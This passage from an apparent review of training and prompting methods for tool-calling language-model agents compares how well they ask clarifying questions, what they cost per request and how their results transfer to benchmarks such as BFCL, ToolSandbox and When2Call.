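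An agent that correctly decides to ask may still not get the information it needs. On vague IN3 requests, CLEAT recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On AskMind, another test with incomplete requests, it answered 48.4% of the tasks correctly but settled every missing point in only 34.9%. It therefore answered at least 13.5% of the tasks correctly while leaving something unresolved.

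The experiments probably understate how much questions bother people. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question only where the benchmark sets one, and otherwise counts only the turns that questions use. Simulated users also never get impatient. A company could set its own penalty, and the controller would then ask fewer questions.

### Costs and results outside the training data

The methods differ in whether a developer pays once during training or on every request:

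| Method | Extra work on each request | Main preparation |
|---|---|---|
| OODA-Tool, four model calls | 2.36 times the response time of direct calling (at 1.7B) | Labels for all four stages |
| H-EPM | 2.72 times the model calls, 2.21 times the tokens | Successful past runs |
| Written advice | Almost no extra model calls | Summaries of past runs |
| StateAlign | None built in | About 30,000 examples, reinforcement learning |
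| TRUST | None built in | Labelled decisions, reinforcement learning |
| CLEAT | A small controller and the questions it asks | Up to about 10,000 simulated continuations |

The extra time matters most when an agent faces a deadline or a customer is waiting on the phone. Speculative calls instead give up some accuracy for speed. Developers could also use OODA-Tool's four stages only before a write call or when a value seems to be missing, much as some planners acted cautiously only after several failures. The version that writes all four stages in one output may be a better choice, because it keeps most of the gain with a single model call.

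Results on other benchmarks vary widely. OODA-Tool's advantage on ToolDial hardly carried over to BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where its 14B agent scored 1.85% and the direct agent 0.60%. An ordinary Qwen3-14B scored 47.6% in tests by Lu and colleagues. The set-ups differ, and Guo and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode, but such a large gap suggests that training on ToolDial damaged the model's general abilities or that the agents could not handle BFCL's format. TRUST improved on ToolSandbox but did worse on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. CLEAT's agent outperformed the alternatives on two games it had not trained on, though both belong to the same collection as two of its training tasks.

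StateAlign has the best evidence of transfer. It raised the scores of five models from three families on BFCL, ToolSandbox and When2Call, and the paper reports finding no BFCL multi-turn or When2Call questions in the training data.

The training results all come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The tool-graph tests included models with up to 120 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, for which the memory brought no consistent benefit either. OODA-Tool's gain when information was missing shrank from 15.9 points at 1.7B to 3.6 at 14B, so it may add little to the strongest models. StateAlign's effect did not shrink in this way. Among the three Qwen3 models, it reduced hallucination without a tool most at 14B, by 8.9 points. Larger models do have room to improve, since gpt-5.4 also often failed to ask for missing parameters on BFCL.
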